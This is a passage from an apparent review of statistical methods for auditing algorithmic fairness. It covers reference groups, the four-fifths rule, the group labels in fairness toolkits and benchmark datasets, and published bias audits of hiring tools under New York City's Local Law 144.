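Naming a few comparisons in advance is hard to reconcile with the concern that a system may treat people with a combination of attributes, such as Black women, worse than either attribute alone would suggest. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that $n$ yes-or-no attributes produce $2^n$ intersectional groups, so adding attributes leaves less data for each group. Their example for Europe has three two-valued attributes, one three-valued attribute for gender, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities or localities, which makes $2^3 \times 3 \times 9 \times 12 = 2{,}592$ groups, excluding age. An audit of 10,000 people would average about four per group, and in a group with only one person, a model's accuracy can only be 0 or 100%.

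Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed in 2018 to give small groups less weight by multiplying each group's gap from the average by the group's share of the population before comparing it with a limit. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the people an audit is supposed to protect. If the limit is 0.01, a group with less than 1% of the population passes even when the model is wrong about every member and right about everyone else. The rule also gives developers a reason not to collect more data on a minority, since a larger share makes the limit harder to meet.

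They set three requirements for any better measure. The standard must not be lower for disadvantaged groups, the measure must apply one idea of fairness consistently, and nobody should be able to improve the score by avoiding data or making knowingly wrong predictions. Their own proposal drops the reference group altogether. Instead of asking whether groups are equal, the auditor asks whether the system works well enough for each of them, by a fixed minimum $c$. If $m$ is a group's accuracy and $n$ its size, the auditor computes

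$$m \pm 1.64\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}$$

The "optimist" presumes the system fair and rejects it only if some group's upper bound is below $c$. The "pessimist" presumes it unfair and accepts it only if every group's lower bound is above $c$. Suppose $c$ is 70% and the system is right about 15 of the 25 people in a group. The bounds are 44% and 76%, so the optimist accepts the system and the pessimist does not. With 1,000 people in the group, even the optimist rejects the system if its accuracy for that group is below 67%.

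Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge that the optimist's rule can give a developer a higher score for having little data. To test whether this happens in practice, they removed members of the group that determined the score from 18 public datasets. Scores tended to rise as they kept more of the group, so they saw no such advantage. The test is limited, however, because they measured accuracy partly on people in the models' training data.

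The proposal has a more basic weakness in very small groups. If a system is right about all three members of a group, the formula gives a standard error of zero and bounds of 100%, so the group passes even when judged by its lower bound. Wang advises against this kind of interval for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1, and recommends a more stable one, such as the Wilson interval. The formula also ignores multiple testing, and the proposal's discussion of corrections assumes that each person belongs to only one group. Finally, a minimum makes sense for accuracy but often not for selection rates, because an employer with ten vacancies and 1,000 applicants cannot promise every group a good chance of a job.

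### One target for every group

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, compare each group's rate with a common target instead of with the highest group's rate. The target can be the overall average, one named group's rate or a fixed number, and a group's disparity is its rate minus the target. Because the auditor doesn't choose the target for being extreme, chance doesn't systematically inflate it. The groups may overlap, so the same audit can cover women, people under 25 and women under 25.

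The auditor can get a guarantee that covers all the groups at once by redrawing the sample many times, recording the largest error across the groups each time, after scaling for group size. The auditor then bases every group's margin on a high percentile of these largest errors. All the bounds hold at once with 95% confidence, so the auditor can look up whichever group seems worst without invalidating the result. The method requires independent observations that the developer did not use for training, and a collection of groups that is not too complex. The guarantee is exact only in large samples. In simulations with a nominal level of 90%, the bounds all held in 82% to 84% of trials with 100 observations and in 88% to 91% with 1,600.

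Cherian and Candès use a looser standard for flagging possible problems, because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false assurance. They apply Benjamini–Hochberg to the groups' p-values. Their proof that this limits the share of false flags assumes that the target is known in advance and that the groups don't overlap or the outcome is yes-or-no. In tests on census data that broke some of these assumptions, the share of flags that were false stayed well below the permitted 10%.

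They applied both methods to COMPAS, the tool that produced the Broward County risk scores ProPublica examined, using data on 6,781 defendants and around 50 groups defined by race, sex and age. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above the average. These included nearly every group of defendants under 25, and among Black defendants the high rates were concentrated in the young. An audit by race alone would have missed this pattern. When they instead measured how often a high-risk label proved correct, they flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25 for low rates.

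The average includes the group itself, so if a group makes up half of the defendants who did not reoffend, the audit can flag it only when its false positive rate is more than 10 points above the rate for everyone else.

### All pairs of groups

In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) avoid a fixed reference in another way. They subtract each group's selection rate from every other group's, keep the sign, and take the largest result. Since they count every pair in both orders, this result equals the widest gap between any two groups. The sign shows which group the system favours.

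The method of estimating the gap is new. The auditor submits one person from each group to the system and receives only the differences between the decisions. The auditor starts with a list of the patterns of differences that the system could produce, removes those that conflict with the answers, and asks only about people on whom the remaining patterns disagree. The developer thus reveals less about the model. The auditor must be able to query the system and know in advance what general type of model it is. The basic version also assumes honest answers, but a second version tolerates a developer who falsifies some of them, provided that similar queries normally get the same answer.

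After 1,000 queries, the method generally had a smaller error than sampling each group directly. When the developer falsified answers with a probability of 40% on COMPAS data, the error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. But the main experiments had only two groups on COMPAS and four on a German credit dataset. The method saves queries, but it doesn't remove the chance variation in who is in the dataset, and the widest gap between groups is still biased upwards.

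### Testing against a tolerance

With a large enough sample, an audit will find almost any gap statistically significant, including gaps too small for anyone to act on. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, therefore test whether a disparity exceeds a tolerance the auditor set beforehand, as Cherian and Candès did with their 5-point margin.

The four-fifths rule also sets a tolerance, but auditors usually apply it to the observed ratio as if that ratio were exact. In the hiring example, the ratio of the Black selection rate to the Asian rate is 0.76, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.90. The data rule out equal selection rates but do not establish that the true ratio is below 0.8.

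Tang and colleagues offer separate tests for certifying a violation and for early screening. The certification tests limit false alarms to a chosen rate, such as 5%, when the true disparity equals the tolerance, and to a lower rate when the disparity is smaller. The screening tests allow more false alarms in order to miss fewer violations. All the tests assume that observations are independent and that the direction of harm is fixed in advance. When the auditor tests many groups, the proof that certification limits false alarms also requires that the groups don't overlap.

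The simulations covered 26 groups of about 38 people each. When every group's disparity was exactly at the tolerance, the certification test wrongly flagged at least one group in 5% of audits, and the two screening tests did so in 27% and 90%. Even with no disparity, the screening tests wrongly flagged at least one group in 23% and 30% of audits. However, the screening tests also detected more violations. When every group's true disparity was twice the tolerance, the certification test detected 29% of the violations and the more sensitive screening test detected 59%. At three times the tolerance, they detected 91% and 95%. The simulations used a continuous score with a bell-shaped distribution, so the figures for yes-or-no decisions could differ.

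On COMPAS, Tang and colleagues compared how often a high-risk label proved correct for Black and for white defendants. They certified with 90% confidence that the rate was at least 2.51 points higher for Black defendants. This is a violation under a tolerance of 1 point but not 3.

Cherian and Candès had calculated the same lower bound as 1.87 points, and Tang and colleagues present theirs as the stronger result. But Tang and colleagues' method assumes that the error in the target is negligible, and they estimated their target, the rate for white defendants, from the same dataset. Cherian and Candès recalculate the target in every redraw, so their margin includes the error in that estimate. Some of the apparent gain in precision may come from treating the reference group's rate as exact.

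## Privileged groups in fairness software and public datasets

To test COMPAS against a tolerance, Tang and colleagues first had to choose a reference group, and they chose white defendants. Many analysts make this choice in the settings of a fairness toolkit, a software package that computes disparities from a table of decisions. Others accept the groups that came with their dataset.

### How three toolkits handle the reference group

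AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), a toolkit that IBM released in 2018, has no default reference group. The user gives it one list of privileged groups and another of unprivileged groups. The software merges the groups within each list and compares the two merged groups.

The software does not check whether the privileged and unprivileged labels make sense. An example in the older AIF360 documentation uses a German credit dataset and treats young men as privileged and everyone else, including older men, as unprivileged. But the dataset's loader, the code that imports it and labels its columns, marks older people as privileged. A user who copied the example would get a result without any warning.

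Aequitas users choose the reference group by one of the three rules described earlier, picking a historically favoured group, the largest group, or the group with the lowest value of the measure. The toolkit then compares every other group with the reference separately. When Saleiro and colleagues tested it with data scientists and policymakers, both groups complained that it had too many measures and no guidance on which suited their problem. In response, the developers added a decision tree for choosing a measure.

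Fairlearn, a toolkit from Microsoft, does not need a reference group. When there are more than two groups, by default it calculates the difference between every pair and reports the largest (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023, *One Model Many Scores*). The user can instead ask for the largest difference between any group's rate and the overall rate.

These designs can give very different results for the same decisions. In the five-group hiring example, an AIF360 user who declares White applicants privileged and everyone else unprivileged gets a gap of 1.8 percentage points. Fairlearn's default gives 18 points, and its alternative gives 10.9. Aequitas, with White applicants as the reference, gives four ratios between 0.84 and 1.20.

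### The four-fifths rule in code

Several toolkits also include a version of the four-fifths rule. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that computer scientists changed the rule when they turned it into a formula. They focus on a definition that Feldman and colleagues published in 2015, under which a dataset has disparate impact if

$$\frac{\Pr(C = \text{YES} \mid X = 0)}{\Pr(C = \text{YES} \mid X = 1)} \le 0.8$$

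Here $C = \text{YES}$ is the favourable decision, $X = 1$ is the majority group and $X = 0$ is everyone else. The formula compares only these two groups and always uses the majority as the reference, rather than the group with the highest selection rate.

The formula agrees with the EEOC's rule only if the majority is also the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 40% of the majority and 60% of a minority, the formula gives 1.5, which passes, while the EEOC's rule gives 0.67, which fails. The formula also defines a low ratio as disparate impact, whereas the EEOC treats it as evidence that calls for further inquiry.

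Watkins and Chen describe two ways to repair the formula. The first takes the smaller of the ratio and its inverse, so that swapping the two groups doesn't change the result. Their inequality for this version has an upper limit of 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5, but it should be 1/0.8, or 1.25. The second divides every group's rate by the highest rate and reports the lowest result. This restores the EEOC's reference group and works for any number of groups.

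They also surveyed seven toolkits and commercial products in February 2022 and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. The seventh, Fairlearn, did not, but they found a data scientist who had looked for a threshold there and then borrowed the one in AIF360. Audit-AI, from the hiring-software company pymetrics, came closest to the EEOC's comparison by dividing the lowest pass rate by the highest, but its documentation called the four-fifths ratio a legal requirement. In its example report, Aequitas also applied the limits of 0.8 and 1.25 to false positive rates, although the EEOC's rule covers only selection rates.

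The 80% figure has little basis even in hiring. Watkins and Chen found no official explanation for it. The earliest source they found for the rule is a set of guidelines drafted in California in 1972. They cite a recollection that the drafters chose 80% as a compromise between those who wanted 70% and those who wanted 90%.

They worry mainly that companies will treat a pass in a toolkit as proof that they have complied with the law, but they have no data on how often this happens. They also acknowledge that Feldman and colleagues adopted the 80% figure only for convenience of notation, and that it is hard to show how much that paper influenced the toolkits.

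### How the standard datasets define privilege

Researchers often test fairness methods on the same few public datasets, and toolkits include these datasets with the groups already labelled. The usual labels are as follows.

| Dataset | Favourable outcome | Privileged groups | Unprivileged groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income over $50,000 | Men; White people | Women; everyone else |
| German Credit | Good credit risk | Men; people aged 25 and over | Women; people under 25 |
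| COMPAS | No accusation of a new crime within two years | Women; Caucasians | Men; everyone else |

Adult consists of the 1994 census records mentioned earlier. According to *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, 30.4% of the men and 10.9% of the women had high incomes, a ratio of 0.36. The rates were 25.4% for white people and 15.3% for non-white people, a ratio of 0.60. The non-white group makes up 14.5% of the records and combines Black people, Asians and Pacific Islanders, American Indians and people recorded as "Other". The documentation for Lale, a machine-learning library that works with AIF360, gives a single ratio of 0.23 for the whole dataset. This is lower than the ratio for sex or race alone, so it probably compares non-white women with white men.

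The $50,000 income threshold in the Adult dataset is arbitrary too. Simson and colleagues cite research showing that the choice of threshold strongly affects how accurate predictions are for some groups, and they avoided Adult partly for this reason.

German Credit records sex only in codes that also describe marital status. The AIF360 loader converts three of these codes to male and two to female. The current AIF360 documentation attributes the age cutoff of 25 to an earlier paper's recommendation. That paper is probably Kamiran and Calders's *Classifying without Discriminating* (2009), which another toolkit, Responsibly, cites in its German Credit loader.

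Splitting borrowers at age 25 makes youngerborrowers the focal group and puts everyone from 25-year-olds to pensioners in the reference group. US employment law, by contrast, protects workers aged 40 and over. If a lender unfairly refused pensioners, an auditor using the split at 25 would not see a disparity against them. The refusals would lower the reference group's approval rate, which would make the lender's treatment of young applicants look better.

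In AIF360's version of COMPAS, the favourable label means that the defendant faced no new accusation afterwards, and it does not depend on the risk score. An analyst who computes a disparity from these labels is therefore comparing groups' rates of new accusations. Choosing women as the privileged group fits these labels if "privileged" means getting the favourable label more often. It makes less sense if the word means historical advantage, the usual reason for choosing men. The newer AIF360 documentation warns that the numerical coding of sex is the opposite of the convention in other datasets, and an example for the AIF360 loader shows users how to make men the privileged group.

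The racial coding depends on which loader the analyst uses. Responsibly's version of the dataset has 3,175 African-American, 2,103 Caucasian, 509 Hispanic, 31 Asian and 11 Native American defendants, and 343 others. With those counts, AIF360's older loader would merge everyone except the Caucasians into a group of 4,069, of whom 78% are Black, so Hispanic defendants would count towards a figure that mostly describes Black defendants. The newer loader keeps the categories separate by default, but has an option that removes everyone who is neither Black nor white. That would drop 894 people, or 14% of the total, including all the Hispanic defendants.

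Some defendants are missing from the data no matter how the analyst codes race. The older AIF360 loader applies the same filters ProPublica used, which exclude, for example, anyone screened with COMPAS more than 30 days before or after their arrest.

### Racial categories in fairness research

Papers on fairness rarely explain such choices. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) examined 60 papers that a leading conference in the field published between 2018 and 2020. The 24 papers that used specific racial categories had 14 different sets of them. Eleven papers compared Black people with white people, three compared white people with everyone else, and two compared Black people with everyone else. None used exactly the categories of the US census.

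Only nine of the 24 papers gave any reason for their categories. Some used whatever was in the data. Others merged groups because their algorithm could handle only two, or because the smaller groups had too few people for a reliable comparison. One paper reported results for seven categories, then five, then two, without explaining the changes. The five-category version had no Asian or Hispanic group, and readers could not tell whether those people had been counted as "Other" or excluded from the analysis.

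Three of the 24 papers explained how they had classified multiracial people, and each did it differently: one had a "mixed" category, one put them in "other" and one excluded them. In the remaining papers, someone with a Black parent and a white parent might have counted in either group, in both or in neither. Abdu and colleagues object that researchers are making a choice with political consequences and leaving readers unable to examine it. They don't think every paper should use the same categories, because different settings can call for different ones.

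Their sample covers the conference's first three years, but two-group comparisons are still in use. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (August 2026) tests its method on Adult and COMPAS. It treats an income over $50,000 as an employer's decision to advance an applicant. It compares men with women and white people with non-white people, and keeps only the two largest racial groups in COMPAS.

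The method changes each person's protected attributes to those of the privileged group, scores the person again and measures how far the original score is above or below the new one. The paper defines the privileged group for each attribute as the one with the higher rate of favourable outcomes. For age, however, it follows employment law and lists people aged 40 and over as disadvantaged, even though older people in the Adult dataset are more likely to have high incomes.

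This may explain why the average shift for Adult's privileged group is +7.5 points, even though the paper's formula should give a shift of zero for anyone who already has all the privileged attributes. An average above zero is possible only if some people in that group have an attribute that the model scores more highly than the supposedly privileged one. That attribute is most likely age.

### Evaluating the same predictions in different ways

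Simson and colleagues measured how much such choices can matter when the predictions stay the same. They used a multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which researchers list the reasonable choices at each step of a study and run every combination. Their models used US census survey data to predict whether people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 had public health insurance. Nine choices about how to build a model produced 61,440 versions.

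They then evaluated each version in 28 ways by combining three choices, none of which changed a model or its predictions. They either compared White people with everyone else or treated nine racial groups separately. They either kept or removed any groups they had left out of the training data. Finally, they used either the full test data or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles residents or US citizens.

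The score was the equalized odds difference, which is the larger of the gaps between groups in the false positive rate and the true positive rate. The true positive rate is the share of people who have the outcome whom the model correctly identifies. The score ranges from 0, which means equal rates, to 1. For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 scores were at least 0.9 apart, and for 5.80% the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1. One model with a typical spread scored 0.638 on the full data with separate groups and 0 under the most favourable evaluation.

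The grouping rule alone can greatly change the measured gap between groups. Suppose that, among people who do not have the predicted outcome, a model flags 10% of 5,000 White people, 12% of 2,000 people in a second group and two of the four people in a third. The widest gap in false positive rates is 40 percentage points if the analyst keeps the three groups separate, but 2.1 points if the analyst merges the second and third.

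But the 40-point gap depends on four people, and four others from the same group might have given a rate of 0% or 100%. The smallest racial group in the insurance study made up about 0.01% of the training data, so chance probably accounts for much of the spread. The results show that an auditor could obtain almost any score for most of these models, but not that most of the models treated a group badly. Simson and colleagues studied one prediction task and do not claim that the same choices would matter as much elsewhere.

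*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (September 2026) compared only two groups, people who were White alone and people who were Black alone, and found that survey weighting reversed the measured effect of model updates on the gap between them. The models predicted employment from census records covering 29 states and ten survey waves. The study compared unchanged copies of the original models with versions that their developers kept updating. When every record counted equally, updating narrowed the gap in false positive rates by an average of 0.69 percentage points. When each record counted according to its survey weight, roughly the number of people it represented, updating widened the gap by 0.53 points.

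Both calculations used the same predictions, and in both the false positive rate for Black people was higher with the updated models, by 0.56 points with equal weights and 1.06 points with survey weights. An auditor who reported only the narrower gap would have presented the update as an improvement, even though it made false positives among Black people more common. The changes are small, and the study reports them as an illustration, without confidence intervals.

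The same study shows that the choice of confidence interval can affect an audit's conclusion. In one set of 2,000 simulated audits, two standard methods produced 95% intervals of the same width from the same data. With the first method, 81 audits reached a firm conclusion about whether updating had changed the disparity, and three were wrong. With the second, 419 reached a firm conclusion and 43 were wrong, including 13 that reported a reduction when there was none.

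### Fairness hacking

Simson and colleagues use "fairness hacking" to mean changing how one evaluates a model until it looks fair. Meding and Hagendorff use it to mean trying many fairness measures and reporting the most favourable. Both practices resemble p-hacking, where a researcher varies the analysis until a result is statistically significant.

The vendor of the tool in the five-group hiring example could do this without miscalculating anything, by merging all the non-White applicants and reporting their combined ratio of 0.96 instead of the 0.70 for Black applicants. An honest analyst could reach the same figure by trying several groupings and stopping at one that seemed sensible. Simson and colleagues show how much freedom analysts have to do this, but they did not study how often auditors do it.

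Their remedy is to publish the results of every reasonable evaluation. This takes little extra computation because the auditor doesn't have to retrain the model, and a regulator or customer could ask for it. A reader could then see whether a favourable score depended on one unusual choice. But the auditor still decides which evaluations are reasonable, and a range of scores from 0 to 1 does little to help a reader decide which one to believe.

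Another remedy is for auditors to make these choices before anyone sees the results. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* recommends setting the margin between a meaningful change and a negligible one in advance, and Wang's advice to name a few primary comparisons beforehand follows the same reasoning. A full plan would also name the reference group, the categories and the comparison pool, and state how the auditor will handle multiracial people and very small groups. The auditor could still run other comparisons, but readers would know which ones were added later. *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* (Mickel, 2024) proposes a standard form, the CIRCSheet, on which researchers document their choice of categories.

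Such a plan gives little protection if the vendor has already tested the tool privately and knows which comparisons it will pass. The plan is more useful if someone else writes it, or if it applies to decisions the tool has not yet made. The choices in the plan also have to be good, because an auditor who commits in advance to comparing White applicants with everyone else will still report 0.96.

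## Published bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of hiring tools and prescribes the groups, the reference group and the formula for each audit. The city enacted the law in late 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

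### What the law requires

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people for jobs in the city, including remote jobs that report to an office there. It covers a tool that uses machine learning to produce a simple output, such as a score or a ranking, if the output substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, considers that condition met only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. For example, if two employers use the same résumé scorer, and one gives the score more weight than anything else while the other weighs it equally with an interview, only the first needs an audit.

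A covered employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year. The auditor normally uses historical data, meaning records from employers' actual use of the tool, and may combine records from several employers and jobs. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, which the law defines only as data that is not historical.

The auditor then sorts applicants by sex (male or female), by seven racial and ethnic categories, and by the 14 combinations of the two. The seven categories are Hispanic, White, Black, Asian, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, Native American or Alaska Native, and two or more races. They come from the EEO-1 report, on which large employers report their workers' sex and race to the EEOC. Unlike the EEOC's Guidelines, the city's law separates Pacific Islanders from Asians and requires the combined groups.

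For a selection tool, which determines who advances, the auditor computes each category's selection rate. For a scoring tool, the auditor computes each category's scoring rate, the share of its members who scored above the median of the whole sample. The impact ratio is a category's rate divided by that of the reference group, the category with the highest rate. The auditor calculates these ratios separately for sex, race and combinations of the two, so each of the three sets has its own reference group.

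Gerchick and colleagues criticise the law for using the median score as the cut-off, which few employers would do. The choice of cut-off can change the impact ratio a great deal. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped scores whose averages are a quarter of a standard deviation apart. About 55% of one group and 45% of the other score above the median, so the audit's impact ratio is 0.82. With the same scores, an employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants would have a ratio of 0.64, and one that rejects only the bottom tenth would have a ratio of 0.95.

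An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratio calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data. In the earlier hiring example, this would make Asian applicants, with a rate of 55%, the reference group instead of Pacific Islanders.

The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and notify applicants that it uses the tool. The law sets no minimum impact ratio and doesn't require an employer to do anything about a low one.

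### One audit: PwC in May 2026

The accounting firm PwC (2026) published an audit of a selection tool that it planned to introduce in June. The auditor used PwC application data from June 2025 to April 2026. The first four columns below give the published results by race. The last two give the ratios recalculated with the overall average or the largest group as the reference.

| Group | Applications | Selection rate | Published ratio | Ratio to average | Ratio to largest group |
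|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more races | 3,955 | 86.22% | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| White | 24,464 | 86.17% | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Black | 6,550 | 83.21% | 0.97 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Hispanic | 6,674 | 80.27% | 0.93 | 1.04 | 1.14 |
| Asian | 41,715 | 70.27% | 0.81 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The reference group is people of two or more races, who submitted less than 5% of the applications. Their selection rate is only 0.05 percentage points above the White rate. If two fewer of their applications had passed, White applicants would have been the reference and the Asian ratio would have rounded to 0.82. Asian applicants submitted half the applications and had the lowest selection rate, so if the largest group had been the reference, no ratio would have been below 1.

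The published ratio for Asian applicants, 0.81, is just above the four-fifths threshold. It would have fallen below the threshold if 539 fewer of the 41,715 Asian applications had passed. The tool rejected 29.7% of Asian applicants and 13.8% of White applicants. Chance cannot explain this 15.9-point gap, which is about 50 times its standard error. Because the EEOC's Guidelines allow exceptions to the four-fifths rule, a ratio of 0.81 does not establish whether the tool has an adverse impact.

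These figures don't show that the tool is unfair either. PwC's table doesn't separate results by job, and Asian applicants may have applied more often for jobs with stricter requirements. It is also unclear what the audit measured. PwC had not yet deployed the tool, and it describes the outcome only as whether an application "passed". That could mean the tool's assessment of old applications or the result of PwC's earlier screening.

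The ratio for women is 0.97 in the results by sex. In the results that combine sex and race, White men are the reference group, and the ratio is 0.81 for both Asian men and Asian women. Those results omit women of two or more races, and PwC gives no reason. Subtracting the men from the total for that category leaves at most 1,435 women, or about 1.7% of the data, so the auditor probably used the option to exclude groups below 2%. The same subtraction gives these women a selection rate of about 86%, so omitting them did not hide a low rate.

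### What 116 audits found

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year searching for audits under the law. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports from 31 organisations. These reports contained 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one position as one audit. They checked the reported impact ratios against the four-fifths rule, although the city does not apply it.

In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. Of the individual breakdowns, 23% contained a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of those cases, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. In the other 59%, both the low-rate group and the reference group varied, with no clear pattern. An auditor who always used White applicants as the reference would still have flagged some of the 59%, wherever the White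 rate was close to the highest, but could have missed the rest.

In an earlier collection of 13 audit reports, Wright and colleagues found that 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. Both this figure and the 53%, which looks much less favourable, can be right because a full audit has up to 23 categories. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 56% chance of containing at least one such ratio. Using the highest observed rate as the reference also biases the ratios downwards, so some low ratios would occur by chance.

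The 116 audits are not all independent evidence. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results, with no explanation, in reports from different employers and sometimes within a single report. They call these "silent duplicates". Reports by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, probably share some analyses. An applicant to one of these companies couldn't tell how much of the published audit described that company's own hiring.

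Three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which kind the rest used. Some of the test data provided no information about a tool's effects. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another audit's test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

HackerRank, which sells coding tests, published audits of tools that detect plagiarism and analyse images. Being selected by these tools is not the preferred outcome, so dividing each group's selection rate by the highest rate makes the worst-treated group the reference. Gerchick and colleagues left these tools out of their analysis of ratios.

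### Why some ratios were above 1

In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1. That cannot happen when an auditor divides every rate by the highest one, so the reference group in those audits did not have the highest rate.

DCI Consulting did nearly all of these audits, for the four employers that used HireVue tools. Because of how DCI combined data, the reference group was sometimes not the most selected group. A made-up example shows how this can happen.

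| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy job | 13 of 20 (65%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Hard job | 20 of 80 (25%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Both jobs | 33 of 100 (33%) | 52 of 100 (52%) |

Group B has the higher overall rate because most of its members applied for the easy job. An auditor might therefore make B the reference group, then compute a ratio within each job and average the two. Group A's ratios are 1.08 and 1.25, so its average is above 1. DCI may have combined its data differently, but any method that chooses the reference group from one calculation and takes the ratios from another can produce ratios above 1.

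The other cause, the 2% option, accounts for only one audit in the collection. Its auditor apparently chose the reference from the groups that made up more than 2% of the data, but also reported a ratio for a smaller group with a higher rate. In the earlier hiring example, the same approach would give Pacific Islander applicants a ratio of 60/55, or 1.09. Not using a tiny group as the baseline is defensible, but a reader who assumes the auditor used the highest rate will misread every ratio in the table.

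The 54% therefore reflects the practice of one auditor with many audits in the collection, and is weak evidence of how often auditors in general misapply the rule. It does show that "the most selected category" is ambiguous once an auditor combines jobs or leaves out small groups.

### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

Auditors can calculate rates only for applicants whose race or sex they know. Of the 116 audits, 83% reported that this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for well over half.

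Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could matter. Suppose that $a$ members of a group applied, the tool selected $s$ of them, and the data is missing for $x$ other applicants. If all $x$ belonged to this group, its true selection rate would be between

$$\frac{s}{a+x} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s+x}{a+x}$$

The lower limit on a group's selection rate is what the rate would be if the tool had rejected all the unidentified applicants, and the upper limit is what it would be if the tool had selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues divided both limits by the highest group's published rate to get limits for the impact ratio. For 70% of the ratios, the lower limit was below 0.8.

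This is close to a worst case, since the unidentified applicants can't all belong to every group at once. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that they had the same mix of races and sexes as the other applicants, the share fell to 28%. They doubt that assumption too, because research on demographic data in employment suggests that people who leave the question blank differ from people who answer it.

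PwC's figures show how an auditor could narrow the limits. A comparison of its results by sex with its combined results shows about 3,900 applications with a known sex but no known race. If all of them came from Asian applicants, the formula would give an Asian impact ratio between 0.75 and 0.84. But the results by sex show that about 3,180 of these applications passed, so the tool rejected only about 720. Even if all 720 rejected applications, and none of the 3,180 that passed, came from Asian applicants, the Asian ratio would be 0.80. This calculation still leaves out applications with neither race nor sex recorded.

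Readers have to work this out because PwC doesn't state how many applications lacked a known race, although the law requires audits to report that number. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also publish the selection rate for applicants of unknown race or sex, which would make the narrower limits easy to calculate.

### How few employers publish audits

All these findings come from employers that chose to publish their audits. Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report.

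These low numbers do not prove that employers are breaking the law. An employer may have no such tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. It may also have emailed the notice, or posted the audit where the students didn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Even PwC, which published its results, reserved the right to argue that its tool is not covered.

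Employers also have a reason not to publish. The city can fine them $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but an audit with a low ratio could help applicants bring a discrimination suit that costs far more. Wright and colleagues suggest that this discretion may explain why nearly all the published ratios are above 0.8. If employers with worse results keep them private, the published audits make hiring tools look better than they are.

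The department mostly waits for complaints. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller's office reported that the department had checked 32 companies and found one not complying. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the department.

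Old audits can disappear as well. Of the 25 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023, only 13 were followed by another in 2024, and some employers posted the new audit at the same web address, overwriting the old one. In 86% of audits, the researchers could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, which the law requires employers to disclose. Without version numbers or similar details, they could not tell whether a ratio had changed because the tool had changed.

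### Is a simple ratio good enough?

In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (2024), Manish Raghavan and Pauline Kim argue that the rule itself is a crude test, apart from how auditors apply it. They say it flags practices that don't need scrutiny and misses practices that do. PwC's audit may be an example of the second error, since a gap of 16 points passes. The first error is likely with small groups, where a few decisions can move the ratio below 0.8.

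A significance test would account for chance better, but Raghavan and Kim point out that all tests that compare selection rates share some limitations. One is that equal rates don't show whether a tool selects people for job-related reasons. They are also concerned about developers who use such a test as a target while building a tool. A developer can adjust a model until its ratio on past applicants is 0.81, but the ratio may fall when the applicants change, and the adjustment may not have made the selection criteria more relevant. Raghavan and Kim want developers and auditors to combine several measures, using information available while a model is being built.

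There is still a good case for publishing the ratio, because an auditor can compute it without access to the model and an applicant can check it with a calculator. It also measures the size of a disparity, which a significance test does not. PwC's table was informative because it gave the number of applications and selections for each group, so readers could test other reference groups and estimate the effect of missing data. The ratio does the most harm when people treat 0.8 as a pass mark. Local Law 144 does not set 0.8 as a pass mark, but some auditors use it as one. One auditor stated that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

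### The federal government and disparate impact

New York City requires employers to publish impact ratios, but the federal government is abandoning disparate-impact liability, the doctrine that made those ratios important. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) on 9 June at the request of the EEOC's chair. The opinion states that the EEOC's interpretation of Title VII is unconstitutional because it allows an employer to be held liable for a disparity regardless of the employer's likely intent.

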